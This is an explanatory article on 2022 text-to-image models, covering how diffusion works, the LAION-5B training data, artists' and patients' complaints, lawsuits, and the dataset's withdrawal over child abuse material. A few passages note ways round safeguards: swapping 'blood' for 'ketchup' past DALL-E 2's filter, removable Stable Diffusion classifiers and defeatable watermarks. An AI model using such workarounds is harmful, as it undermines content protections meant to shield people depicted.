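# Ars Technica's 2022 coverage of AI image generators and deepfake risk

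## The image generators of 2022 and the reporter who covered them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Three of them reached the public in 2022: DALL-E 2, from the San Francisco company OpenAI; Midjourney, from a small research lab of the same name; and Stable Diffusion, which the London start-up Stability AI released with academic partners. The programs were a curiosity at first, but within months they could fake a photograph of a politician or imitate a working illustrator.

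Ars Technica, a technology news site that Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded in 1998 and that the publisher Condé Nast bought ten years later, covered the new models mainly through Benj Edwards, its reporter on AI and the history of technology. Independent reference works cite three of Edwards's articles from that autumn by headline and date:

- "Have AI image generators assimilated your art? New tool lets you check" (September 15, 2022)
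- "Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set" (September 21, 2022)
- "Stable Diffusion in your pocket? 'Draw Things' brings AI images to iPhone" (November 10, 2022)

In December, Ars covered fake photos of an invented man, as well as DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a particular subject from a few pictures. All information here about the content of these articles comes from other outlets' accounts.

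Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards by early March 2026, after a February article included quotes that an AI tool had fabricated. Fisher, the editor-in-chief, wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Neither Harrison Dupré nor TheWrap, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), reported any doubt about the 2022 articles.

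### How a prompt becomes a picture

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models. VentureBeat explained that such a model learns by gradually adding noise to its training pictures and then learning to remove it. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise, with no picture underneath, and produce a clean, new image.

Stable Diffusion has three parts. The first is an image compressor, called a variational autoencoder. One half of it shrinks a picture to a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps the main content, and the other half expands the grid back into pixels. The second part is the denoising network, which has 860 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The third is a text encoder with 123 million parameters, which converts words into numbers that the denoising network can use. The developers took it ready-made from CLIP, an OpenAI model that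 measures how well a caption fits a picture.

During training, the compressor shrinks a captioned picture, the software adds noise to the small grid, and the denoising network practices removing that noise with the encoded caption as a guide. Once training is over, a user's prompt becomes a picture in four steps:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills a small grid with random noise. A starting number, the seed, fixes the noise, so the same seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same picture again.
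3. The denoising network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of it. This repeats for as many rounds as the user chooses, with the encoded prompt feeding into the network each time. Fewer rounds are quicker but can leave visible flaws.
4. The second half of the compressor expands the cleaned grid into a full-size image.

Another setting controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In the last rounds of training, the developers withheld the caption from a tenth of the examples, so the network also learned to remove noise without text to guide it. When generating a picture, the program can therefore make two noise estimates in each round, *e*₁ with the prompt and *e*₀ without it, and combine them as *e*₀ + *s*(*e*₁ − *e*₀), where *s* is the setting. At *s* = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect, and a larger *s* exaggerates the difference the prompt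 makes.

The program can also start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. It can add a chosen amount of noise to the picture and clean it up under a new prompt, or redraw only a region that the user has marked. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a crude, flat-colored drawing of a domed city in a desert that the model had turned into a detailed science-fiction painting with the same layout. The technique works just as well on a photograph of a real person, which is one reason it worried people.

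Diffusion does not cut and paste from stored pictures, as Axios explained in *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022). The file sizes support this. Willison put the finished model at about 4.2 gigabytes, and the English-language part of its training data held some 2.3 billion images, so the model has less than two bytes per image on average. However, a model can retain some pictures far better than others.

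### Where the training pictures came from

The training images for Stable Diffusion came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION released in March 2022. Stability AI was one of its funders. LAION had started a year earlier by trying to recreate the 400 million captioned images that OpenAI used to train CLIP but never published. LAION-5B used the same method on a larger scale.

LAION built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Its software searched the code of each page for image tags and recorded the web address of every image it found. For captions, it used alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. Many of these descriptions are useless, so the software used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text did not appear to match. It would tend to discard a photo of a dog labeled with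 a camera's file number, but would keep the same photo labeled "brown dog on a beach." The final dataset contained 5.85 billion pairs of text and web address. LAION did not host the images, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them from those addresses.

The makers of Stable Diffusion used software to narrow this down further. They trained first on English-language pairs and on high-resolution images, then finished on a subset of about 600 million. To select that subset, one program predicted how people would rate each picture's looks out of ten and kept those at five or above, and another removed images that probably had a watermark.

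These filters check whether a picture matches its caption, whether it is sharp, and whether people would like it, but not who made it, who appears in it, or whether either person agreed to its use. An illustrator's portfolio and a patient's medical photograph, the subjects of Edwards's two September articles, could both pass even if every filter worked as intended.

### Three ways to release a model

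The three models use similar methods, and the companies put them into the world on very different terms.

| | DALL-E 2 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Announced April 6, 2022; invitations to a million people on a waiting list from July 20; open to all September 28 | Open beta July 12, 2022 | Public release August 22, 2022 |
| Where it ran | OpenAI's servers | Midjourney's servers, through the chat service Discord | The user's own computer, or a website |
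| Model weights | Private | Private | Free to download |
| Limits on content | Filters on prompts and images, bans for repeat offenders | A list of banned words | License terms and a filter that users could remove |

OpenAI was the most cautious. It removed violent and sexual images from the training data, hired outsiders to look for problems, and blocked prompts that named famous people. Parmy Olson noted in a Bloomberg Opinion column, carried by the Taipei Times (2022), that the ban extended to politically sensitive topics such as Ukraine. The word filter caught "blood" but let "ketchup" and "red liquid" through. Even so, the precautions seem to have held overall. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive material out of DALL-E 2. Part of their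 evidence was anecdotal, from posts by Reddit users who had tried to make pornography with it and often lost their accounts.

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, ran the service more loosely. Users typed a command into a Discord chat and a bot replied with four pictures. Midjourney banned words for sexual and very violent material, as well as the names of some political and religious figures, including Chinese president Xi Jinping. The model ran only on the company's machines, so Midjourney could change the list at any time. In 2023 it replaced the list with an AI system that judged each prompt as a whole.

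Stable Diffusion had open weights, meaning that its developers published the parameters for anyone to download, run or alter at home. It needed about 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory at release, and a later optimized version needed as little as 2.4. For people without a suitable computer, Stability AI ran a website that cost about one US cent per image by The Conversation's estimate, when DALL-E 2 cost over ten times that.

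Stable Diffusion's safeguards were weak. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a license that makes ethical and legal use "your responsibility" and must accompany every copy. The license forbids harassment, libel and the exploitation of minors, among other things. The download included a safety classifier, which removes unwanted images from the output, but the company said users could "readily" adjust its settings. An invisible watermark marked each picture as artificial, but resizing or rotating the picture could defeat it. Stability AI had first planned to give the weights only to people who applied and explained their purpose. Casper and colleagues wrote that this plan hardly mattered because the weights leaked online a few days before the release.

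### The argument over open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt, so it can refuse requests, close accounts, and repair filters that fail. Once it publishes the weights, it can't control how others run their copies, and the filter works only for users who leave it on. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* noted that the company behind the model tried to block some of the most objectionable images with an update in July 2023, but that the open release still let anyone remove the protections when building a new application. Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. Users can fine-tune a model to add abilities the developers never included, such as producing a good likeness of a particular person.

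Olson tried the program in August 2022 and got pictures of the British prime minister Boris Johnson dancing awkwardly with a young woman, the actor Tom Cruise walking through the rubble of Ukraine, and the Palace of Westminster on fire. Olson wrote in the Taipei Times that most of the Johnson and Cruise pictures looked fake, though some might have fooled a credulous viewer. Someone using Photoshop could have made better fakes, but Photoshop takes skill and costs money, while anyone could keep pressing a button in this program until something convincing came out.

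Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI in 2020, defended the release. He ran the company until he resigned in March 2024, after what Fortune (2024) described as a months-long campaign by investors to force him out. In his main argument, he told Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models, and that he worried more about the public's access to AI than about harm from his software. He also thought that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway," that people would learn to distrust pictures, and that 99 percent of users would mean well. He told TechCrunch, in remarks that Axios reprinted, that "it is on the user to use it as they will."

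There was also a practical case for open release. Stability AI (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that developers can freely use and adapt an open model to build new applications, and the first week's projects support this. Willison listed a Photoshop plugin in development, a free interface for home computers, instructions for running the model on a Mac, and a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* that someone had redrawn frame by frame in a 3D style. OpenAI's customers could not have built most of this because they had no direct access to the model.

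Casper and colleagues were unmoved, seeing no basic social benefit in general-purpose image generators apart from entertainment. They weighed that against the harm that fake sexual images do to the people depicted, most of whom are women. Reddit had already banned several forums for AI-made pornography. The group accepted that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon." A freely downloadable rival had appeared less than five months after DALL-E 2, which had safeguards, and they thought every month of delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. They also blamed OpenAI for proving that such a generator could be built, publishing many of the details, and mentioning copycats only in passing in its long report on risks.

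"Copycat" is too strong a word. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration, but researchers in Munich had developed the underlying method, latent diffusion, in 2021, and LAION-5B came out a month before OpenAI's announcement. Mostaque put the cost of training at $600,000, which many companies could afford. Somebody would very likely have published a comparable model before long, as Olson conceded despite disliking the release, so there is good reason to doubt that Stability AI could have kept such tools from the public for years. That does not excuse the choice of release date or the removable filter. The 99 percent figure is not very reassuring either. It was a guess, and even if it were correct, ten thousand of every million users would have bad intentions and a tool that nobody monitors.

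Olson's own objection was to the idea that free software "democratizes" AI. Democracy depends on governance, and Olson saw little here beyond several thousand developers and supporters debating on Discord when it would be safe to release the model.

Stability AI addressed some of its critics' concerns in version 2.0, released in November 2022, by retraining the model from scratch on filtered data and restricting sexual images. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque told users on Discord the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model that could make both was a recipe for disaster. Some users called this censorship. Filtering the training data is a stronger safeguard than a removable classifier, because a user has to retrain the model to get around it. But the earlier versions stayed in circulation, and Stability AI could not recall copies people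 had already downloaded.

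## Artists' work in the training data

Edwards's article of September 15, 2022 covered Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search LAION-5B for their own pictures. Spawning, a group that includes the Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, had just released the site. DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating AI* includes Herndon's announcement from September 14. Until then, artists who suspected that a developer had used their work had no easy way to check.

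Visitors could type in keywords, such as their own names, or upload a picture. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) describes a test with a published photograph that found a match with "97% similarity." Another search turned up more photos from the same shoot.

The search relied on CLIP, the model LAION had used to discard bad captions. CLIP converts any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and similar things get similar lists. The site compared the list for a visitor's picture or phrase with lists computed in advance for the whole dataset, and showed the images whose lists were closest. This method can find a resized copy that a search for an identical file would miss. It also returns pictures that merely look alike, so visitors had to judge the results.

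A match meant that LAION-5B contained a link to the picture, but it did not prove that a particular model was trained on the picture, because Stable Diffusion's developers used only part of the dataset. The site could not show whether DALL-E 2 was trained on a picture, because OpenAI has never published that model's training data.

Finding a picture in the training data did not remove it from a finished model. Each training image slightly adjusts the same parameters, so a developer has no separate file to delete for each illustration. The sure way to remove an image's influence is to retrain the model without it. In September 2023 Spawning announced that it was working with researchers at Northeastern University who had found a way to remove concepts from trained models. Spawning's post, reprinted in Dataconomy's *Have I Been Trained* (2023), said only that this "may enable" artists to opt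 out of existing models. The study was to remove a list of artists, which could stop a model from imitating them on request but would not undo the copying of their work.

### Twelve million of the pictures

Have I Been Trained could find a particular picture, but it gave little idea of what the dataset contained as a whole. The writer Andy Baio and Simon Willison had already examined part of the dataset to find out. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison (2022) explained that they took every image in one published subset, which was limited to images with a predicted score of six or more for visual appeal. The subset had 12,096,835 entries, few enough to fit in a cheap searchable database. These were about 2 percent of the images used in the last stages of training and 0.5 percent of those used at the start.

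Willison then counted how many images came from each web domain. Five of them supplied over a fifth of the sample:

| Source | Images | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 1,043,949 | 8.6% |
| Fine Art America, a seller of art prints | 601,106 | 5.0% |
| 123RF, a stock photo agency | 497,244 | 4.1% |
| Shopify, a host for online shops | 241,632 | 2.0% |
| SmugMug, a host for photographers' galleries | 225,582 | 1.9% |

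80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion’s AI* reported that nearly half of a sample of Stable Diffusion's training images came from 100 domains. WordPress blogs on several domains supplied 6.8 percent of the sample, according to figures in Good Internet's *Stable Diffusion is creative Napalm and I love it*.

The images in this sample were chosen for their looks rather than at random. That favors polished pictures, so print shops and stock agencies probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the full training set. The count also shows where LAION found each picture, not who made it. Pinterest users mostly post other people's images, so the work of an artist who had never used the site could still have entered the dataset through it.

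Baio and Willison also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade came up most often, followed by Vincent van Gogh, Leonid Afremov and Claude Monet. All four were dead by 2022, though Kinkade's and Afremov's work is still in copyright. The complaints came from living artists such as Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator whose name had become popular in prompts. He told Forbes that a search for his name now brought up more AI pictures than his own work. PetaPixel, which quoted the interview, added that people were also using photographers' names in prompts.

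### A model named after Hollie Mengert

Rutkowski was famous enough for the model to have learned his name, but most people were not. When Stable Diffusion came out, Baio tried to generate portraits of himself and failed because the training data contained too few photos of him. Within weeks, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth removed this protection for people who rarely appeared in the training data.

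In the fall of 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada, used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. The training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than two dollars. Kalu published the model under an open license and announced it on Reddit. Users added "holliemengert artstyle" to their prompts to get pictures in Mengert's style. Mengert heard about the model from friends and fans the next day. Baio (2022) interviewed them both for *Invasive Diffusion*.

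Mengert found the model "invasive" and would have refused if Kalu had asked to use her pictures. She could not have given permission for some of them anyway, because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. She also thought the model was not very good, because it picked up brush textures and some colors and shapes but missed the expressions and relatable characters that get an illustrator hired. She was most bothered that it was named after her, because she could have kept some distance from an anonymous tool that produced strange pictures.

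Kalu did not know Mengert's work until he helped another Reddit user who was struggling to train a model on it. He was a comics fan who wanted to make a series of his own, which would have taken years by hand. He thought the training was legal, that nobody could copyright a style, and that the technology was coming regardless. On Reddit, he argued that people who used the ordinary Stable Diffusion should not feel superior, since they were also contributing to "the destruction of the current industry." He was less certain when Baio asked whether an artist should have any say. He conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them."

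The dispute combines complaints about copying pictures to train a model, imitating a style, and using someone's name. They need separate answers.

The copying took place before the model produced any pictures, so this complaint doesn't depend on whether the results look like Mengert's work, and Kalu's point about style doesn't answer it. But copyright protects a picture's owner, and Mengert did not own the pictures she made for clients. If the law required permission for training, Disney could presumably grant it for those pictures without consulting her.

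Kalu was broadly right about the law on style. Copyright does not generally protect an artist's overall style, and illustrators have always borrowed from one another. Any protection has come mostly from the AI companies. In March 2025, after users posted large numbers of ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, OpenAI limited imitations of living artists. A company can't enforce that kind of limit on a model people run on their own computers.

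When Baio passed on Mengert's reaction, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion within minutes and added a note that Mengert was not affiliated with it. He said he had used her name because he did not want to hide whose work he had trained on. That is a fair reason, but credit can also create an unwanted association. He could not change the phrase users typed, because the model had already learned it, and the renamed model still imitated Mengert's work. Two days later, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

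### Opt-out or prior consent

Spawning thought developers should get artists' consent before training on their work. Stability AI gave it an opt-out instead, which lets developers use a work unless its owner objects. In December 2022, Spawning announced that Stability AI would respect such objections when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. According to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*, artists had until March 3, 2023 to register them.

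Opt-out requests covered about 80 million works, or 1.4 percent of LAION-5B. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), about 40,000 of these, or one in two thousand, were individual works that people had opted out using the search tool Have I Been Trained. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation, a portfolio site, and large rights holders such as the picture agency Shutterstock.

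*Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, called opt-outs ineffective and accused developers of shifting their burdens onto others. Artists have to hear about the tool, search for every copy of every picture, including the ones strangers put on Pinterest, and object before a deadline. If they do nothing, their work stays in the dataset. The opt-out covered only a future model, although Stable Diffusion had already been public for months.

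Developers reply that they don't need permission, because a model learns from pictures and makes new ones instead of republishing them. That would make an opt-out a courtesy. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley wrote in the Texas Law Review that training sets are too large for anyone to license everything in them, so a right to be paid would in effect be a ban. Timothy B. Lee argued in Ars Technica that if the artists won in court, the likely beneficiaries would be Google, Microsoft and Meta, which can afford licenses and have large collections of users' data to draw on.

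Lee's worry seems better founded than Casey and Lemley's. A handful of platforms and agencies registered 79 million objections in under three months, and they could presumably negotiate on the same scale. Negotiated deals would still leave out the millions of pictures on blogs and sites like Pinterest, where the host does not own the rights. They would also favor developers with money, and the payments might go to agencies and studios while illustrators like Mengert got nothing. Prior consent is still the fairer default, since the developer knows training is about to happen and the artist usually doesn't, but it would protect artists less than its supporters hope.

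### The cases in court

In the European Union, the opt-out has a legal basis in a 2019 directive, which allows commercial developers to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right. The directive gives scientific researchers a wider exception that owners cannot opt out of. The photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules in Hamburg by suing LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption. The court dismissed the suit in September 2024 because it found that LAION was doing research, and Kneschke lost an appeal in December 2025. The case was about assembling a dataset and did not settle whether a company may train a commercial model on one.

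Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 and lost most of its case in November 2025. It had dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. The main remaining question was whether the finished model was itself an unlawful copy. The High Court held that it was not, because the model does not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark point over generated images that carried its watermark. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to reverse the copyright ruling.

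German courts have been tougher when a model can reproduce a work. In November 2025 GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, beat OpenAI in Munich after showing that ChatGPT returned song lyrics almost word for word. It won again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. These rulings help songwriters more than they help most illustrators, since researchers have extracted near-copies of only a tiny share of Stable Diffusion's training images.

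In the United States, the main question is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copy and whether it damages the market for the original. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. In their first complaint, they wrongly described Stable Diffusion as a "complex collage tool" that could reproduce any of its training images. Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of that complaint in October 2023, but allowed a broader version to proceed in August 2024.

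The artists are still waiting for a decision on fair use. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reported that the hearing, at which Judge Orrick could decide some claims without a trial, is now set for September 29, 2027. He has not set a trial date, but wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays. The copyright claims continue against all four companies. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which covers false endorsement. In those claims, the artists object to a list of names that Midjourney promoted as styles its program could imitate. Mengert made a similar complaint about her own name.

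Rulings on text give the artists some hope but no clear precedent. In 2025 one California judge found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, though its use of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defense, holding that Ross Intelligence had no right to copy the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). The ruling may not apply to image models, because Ross was making a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters' research service and its program did not generate new text.

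Market harm may be the artists' best argument. The US Copyright Office has suggested that a model that produces work in a particular style could hurt the market for the originals and weaken a fair use defense. Although nobody can own a style, it would then matter in court as evidence of harm.

Companies with big catalogs have also sued. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling it a "bottomless pit of plagiarism," and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios have an advantage over most illustrators because copyright can protect a recognizable character as well as a particular drawing of it.

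Midjourney has asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios answered that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

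The same account describes a September 29, 2026 order that requires Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the images, videos and captions used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The copy goes into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts, so illustrators still cannot search it for their own work.

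## Private medical photos in the training data

A San Francisco artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photo of her face to Have I Been Trained, a site Spawning built for artists looking for their work. The site returned two photos of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013. She posted about them on Twitter on September 16, 2022, and Edwards reported the case five days later.

Lapine had agreed only to let the doctor keep the photos in her medical file. She posted the signed form, and according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set*, she had marked on it that he could not show the photos to anyone. The doctor died in 2018. Lapine believes someone stole the photos from his files and they ended up online. "It's the digital equivalent of receiving stolen property," she told Ars. Nobody has confirmed the theft, and Biometric Update's *Private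 medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* called the photos' route online "anyone's guess."

The photos did not carry her name, but the search required only another picture of her face, so a stranger with a snapshot of her could have run it too. Hong, Hutson and colleagues warned in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that people could also use LAION's own search tool to gather personal information about others.

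Biometric Update reported that Ars confirmed the photos were in LAION-5B and found "thousands of similar patient medical record photos" there. Not all of these were necessarily leaked, since some patients let their doctors publish such pictures.

### Who could take the photos down

Lapine asked on LAION's Discord server about her photos, and an engineer suggested that she ask the website hosting them to remove them. LAION still takes this view. According to its *Questions, answered*, its datasets contain only links, so "there is nothing to remove," and anyone who wants a picture off the web should contact the host.

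There is a good argument for going to the host first, because deleting the picture there breaks the link for everyone, while deleting only LAION's link leaves the picture online for the next crawler to find. The paper *LAION-5B* states in an appendix that pictures deleted at the source would be "automatically removed" from the dataset.

Deleting an original picture only prevents people from downloading it afterward. Developers who had already trained on LAION-5B had made their own copies, which the deletion does not affect. The dataset's creators estimated that ten machines could download the whole set in a week.

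Hong and colleagues tested a sample of links from CommonPool, a similar dataset whose links all worked in March 2023, and found that 21.4 percent had failed by April 2025. Some of these were probably connection errors, but in about a fifth of the failures the server refused access. A developer who downloaded the dataset in 2023 could still have all the pictures behind those links.

The same picture may also appear on more than one site. The team traced a document showing an American's social security number to a social media account in that person's name. They found the same image on another site that the dataset covered, so deleting the original post would have left a copy online.

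LAION can delete its link to a picture whether or not the host removes the picture. In 2022 it accepted removal requests only if the picture appeared with identifying details such as a name or address. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* concluded that Lapine had little chance of getting a removal. LAION now lets EU citizens request the removal of an entry if the picture shows them. It will delete the entry from its own copies and from future releases, but it can't remove it from old releases that circulate on file-sharing networks.

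LAION knew that something like this could happen, although the most obvious culprit is whoever let the photos out of the doctor's files, followed by the site that published them. In the *LAION-5B* appendix, the dataset's creators answered a question about whether the data might include material protected by doctor–patient confidentiality. They said they had assumed anything openly available online "was intended to be shared freely," but that some websites might have published confidential data. They treated websites that allowed crawlers as having consented, but conceded that the people in the photos might not have, and they did not notify those people.

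The creators also warned that using the uncurated dataset for production models was "neither safe nor responsible." Five months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose developers had filtered the data, but not for consent. Developers can't use LAION's defense, because they have to hold the pictures during training. They were therefore better placed than the host or LAION to keep patients' photos out of the model, and only they can retrain it without those photos.

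European data protection law seems to favor Lapine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health information even when it is already public. Hong and colleagues explain that one exception covers information people have clearly made public themselves. A photo leaked from a doctor's files does not meet that condition. The law binds organizations based in the EU, so it should apply to LAION even though Lapine lives in California. However, it makes some allowances for research. California's privacy law would probably help her less, because it exempts information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, and it may not cover nonprofits.

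### From a link to a copy

Lapine told Ars that her photo had leaked and that "now it's part of a product." That may be true, but a link to the photo in the dataset does not prove it, and a model trained on a photo may still be unable to reproduce it.

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's behavior whether a picture was in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues did this with small models, correctly identifying over 70 percent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. But their method requires training a set of comparison models, some with the picture and some without it, which would be very expensive for a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

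They also tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce its training pictures. A model is much more likely to memorize a picture that appears many times in its training data, so they selected the 350,000 most duplicated ones. They used the caption of each as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from different random noise, 175 million in all. Different noise normally gives a different picture. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected that the model had memorized something, and compared the result with the training picture using this formula:

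*D* = √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *n*)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the matching color values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the team counted a picture as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less.

They found 94 copies this way. Checking the thousand most likely candidates by eye brought the total to 109, about one in 3,200 of the pictures they had tried. In 58 percent of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognizable person.

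Stable Diffusion can reproduce photos of real people, but it rarely does, even when researchers test the images it is most likely to reproduce. Most of the extracted pictures had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data, and a private medical photo is unlikely to appear online that often. The researchers also could not extract any of 10,000 pictures they chose for being unusual.

Imagen, a Google model that was not public, performed worse. It reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attributed this to Imagen's greater capacity and to longer training on a smaller dataset. Stable Diffusion very probably could not reproduce Lapine's photos, but their rarity would not guarantee her privacy with every model.

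Removing duplicate images before training reduces copying. LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicates, a figure cited in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers removed duplicates from its training data, and exact copying is much rarer in models trained this way, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Some memorization remains, however. *Broken Memories* (2026) still used 219 prompts associated with memorized images in its tests on version 2.1.

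### Child abuse material and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset on December 19, 2023, because a study by David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had found that it linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel published the findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

Thiel's team examined more than 32 million entries, focusing on those LAION's own safety classifier had marked as unsafe. They mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to view the pictures themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated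 1,008 of them. The researchers thought the second figure was probably "a significant undercount," as quoted in The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION (2023) repeated that its datasets contained only links. But after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that the GDPR required the immediate deletion of the abuse material. Deleting the links could not remove the material from existing downloads. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

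It is less clear how much of the material went into finished models. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* stated flatly that developers had trained models on it. Stability AI told The Register that it had used a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but would not say whether that subset contained any of the material. It also said that Runway had released version 1.5, which the Stanford team studied. The Stanford report made only cautious claims about the effect on a model's output. It put more emphasis on repeated copies of the same image, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

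The report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway later removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

On August 30, 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset with 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) had compared the old dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organizations and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It called 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit applies only to images the organizations already knew about. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had high risk scores and suspicious keywords.

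LAION urged everyone with the old dataset to switch to the new one or use it to clean their copies, but it couldn't force them to. LAION did not describe a similar search for patients' photos.

### Children's photos, résumés and identity papers

The cleaned dataset also left out 399 links reported by Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch (2024) announced in June that it had found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and its *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 in July. For each report, the group reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 5,900 entries. It was presumably looking for children rather than sampling at random, so these figures can't be used to estimate a total.

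One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys and the name of their preschool. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of YouTube's search results by setting it to "unlisted." Like Lapine, the creator had tried to limit who would see the pictures.

LAION promised to remove the photos but again urged families to get them taken off the web. It also disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim, although Nasr and colleagues had already extracted near-identical photos of recognizable people from such a model. Human Rights Watch, on the other hand, overstated the risk when it called these models "notorious" for leaking private information, given how much work it took to extract 109 pictures.

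Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that LAION had removed the photos the group identified. LAION said that only some of the 399 links led to private information, but that it had removed them all to be safe. Human Rights Watch could do this research only because the dataset was public, and Stability AI has since become less open about its sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that the company described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, only as "a wide variety of data," including synthetic and filtered public data.

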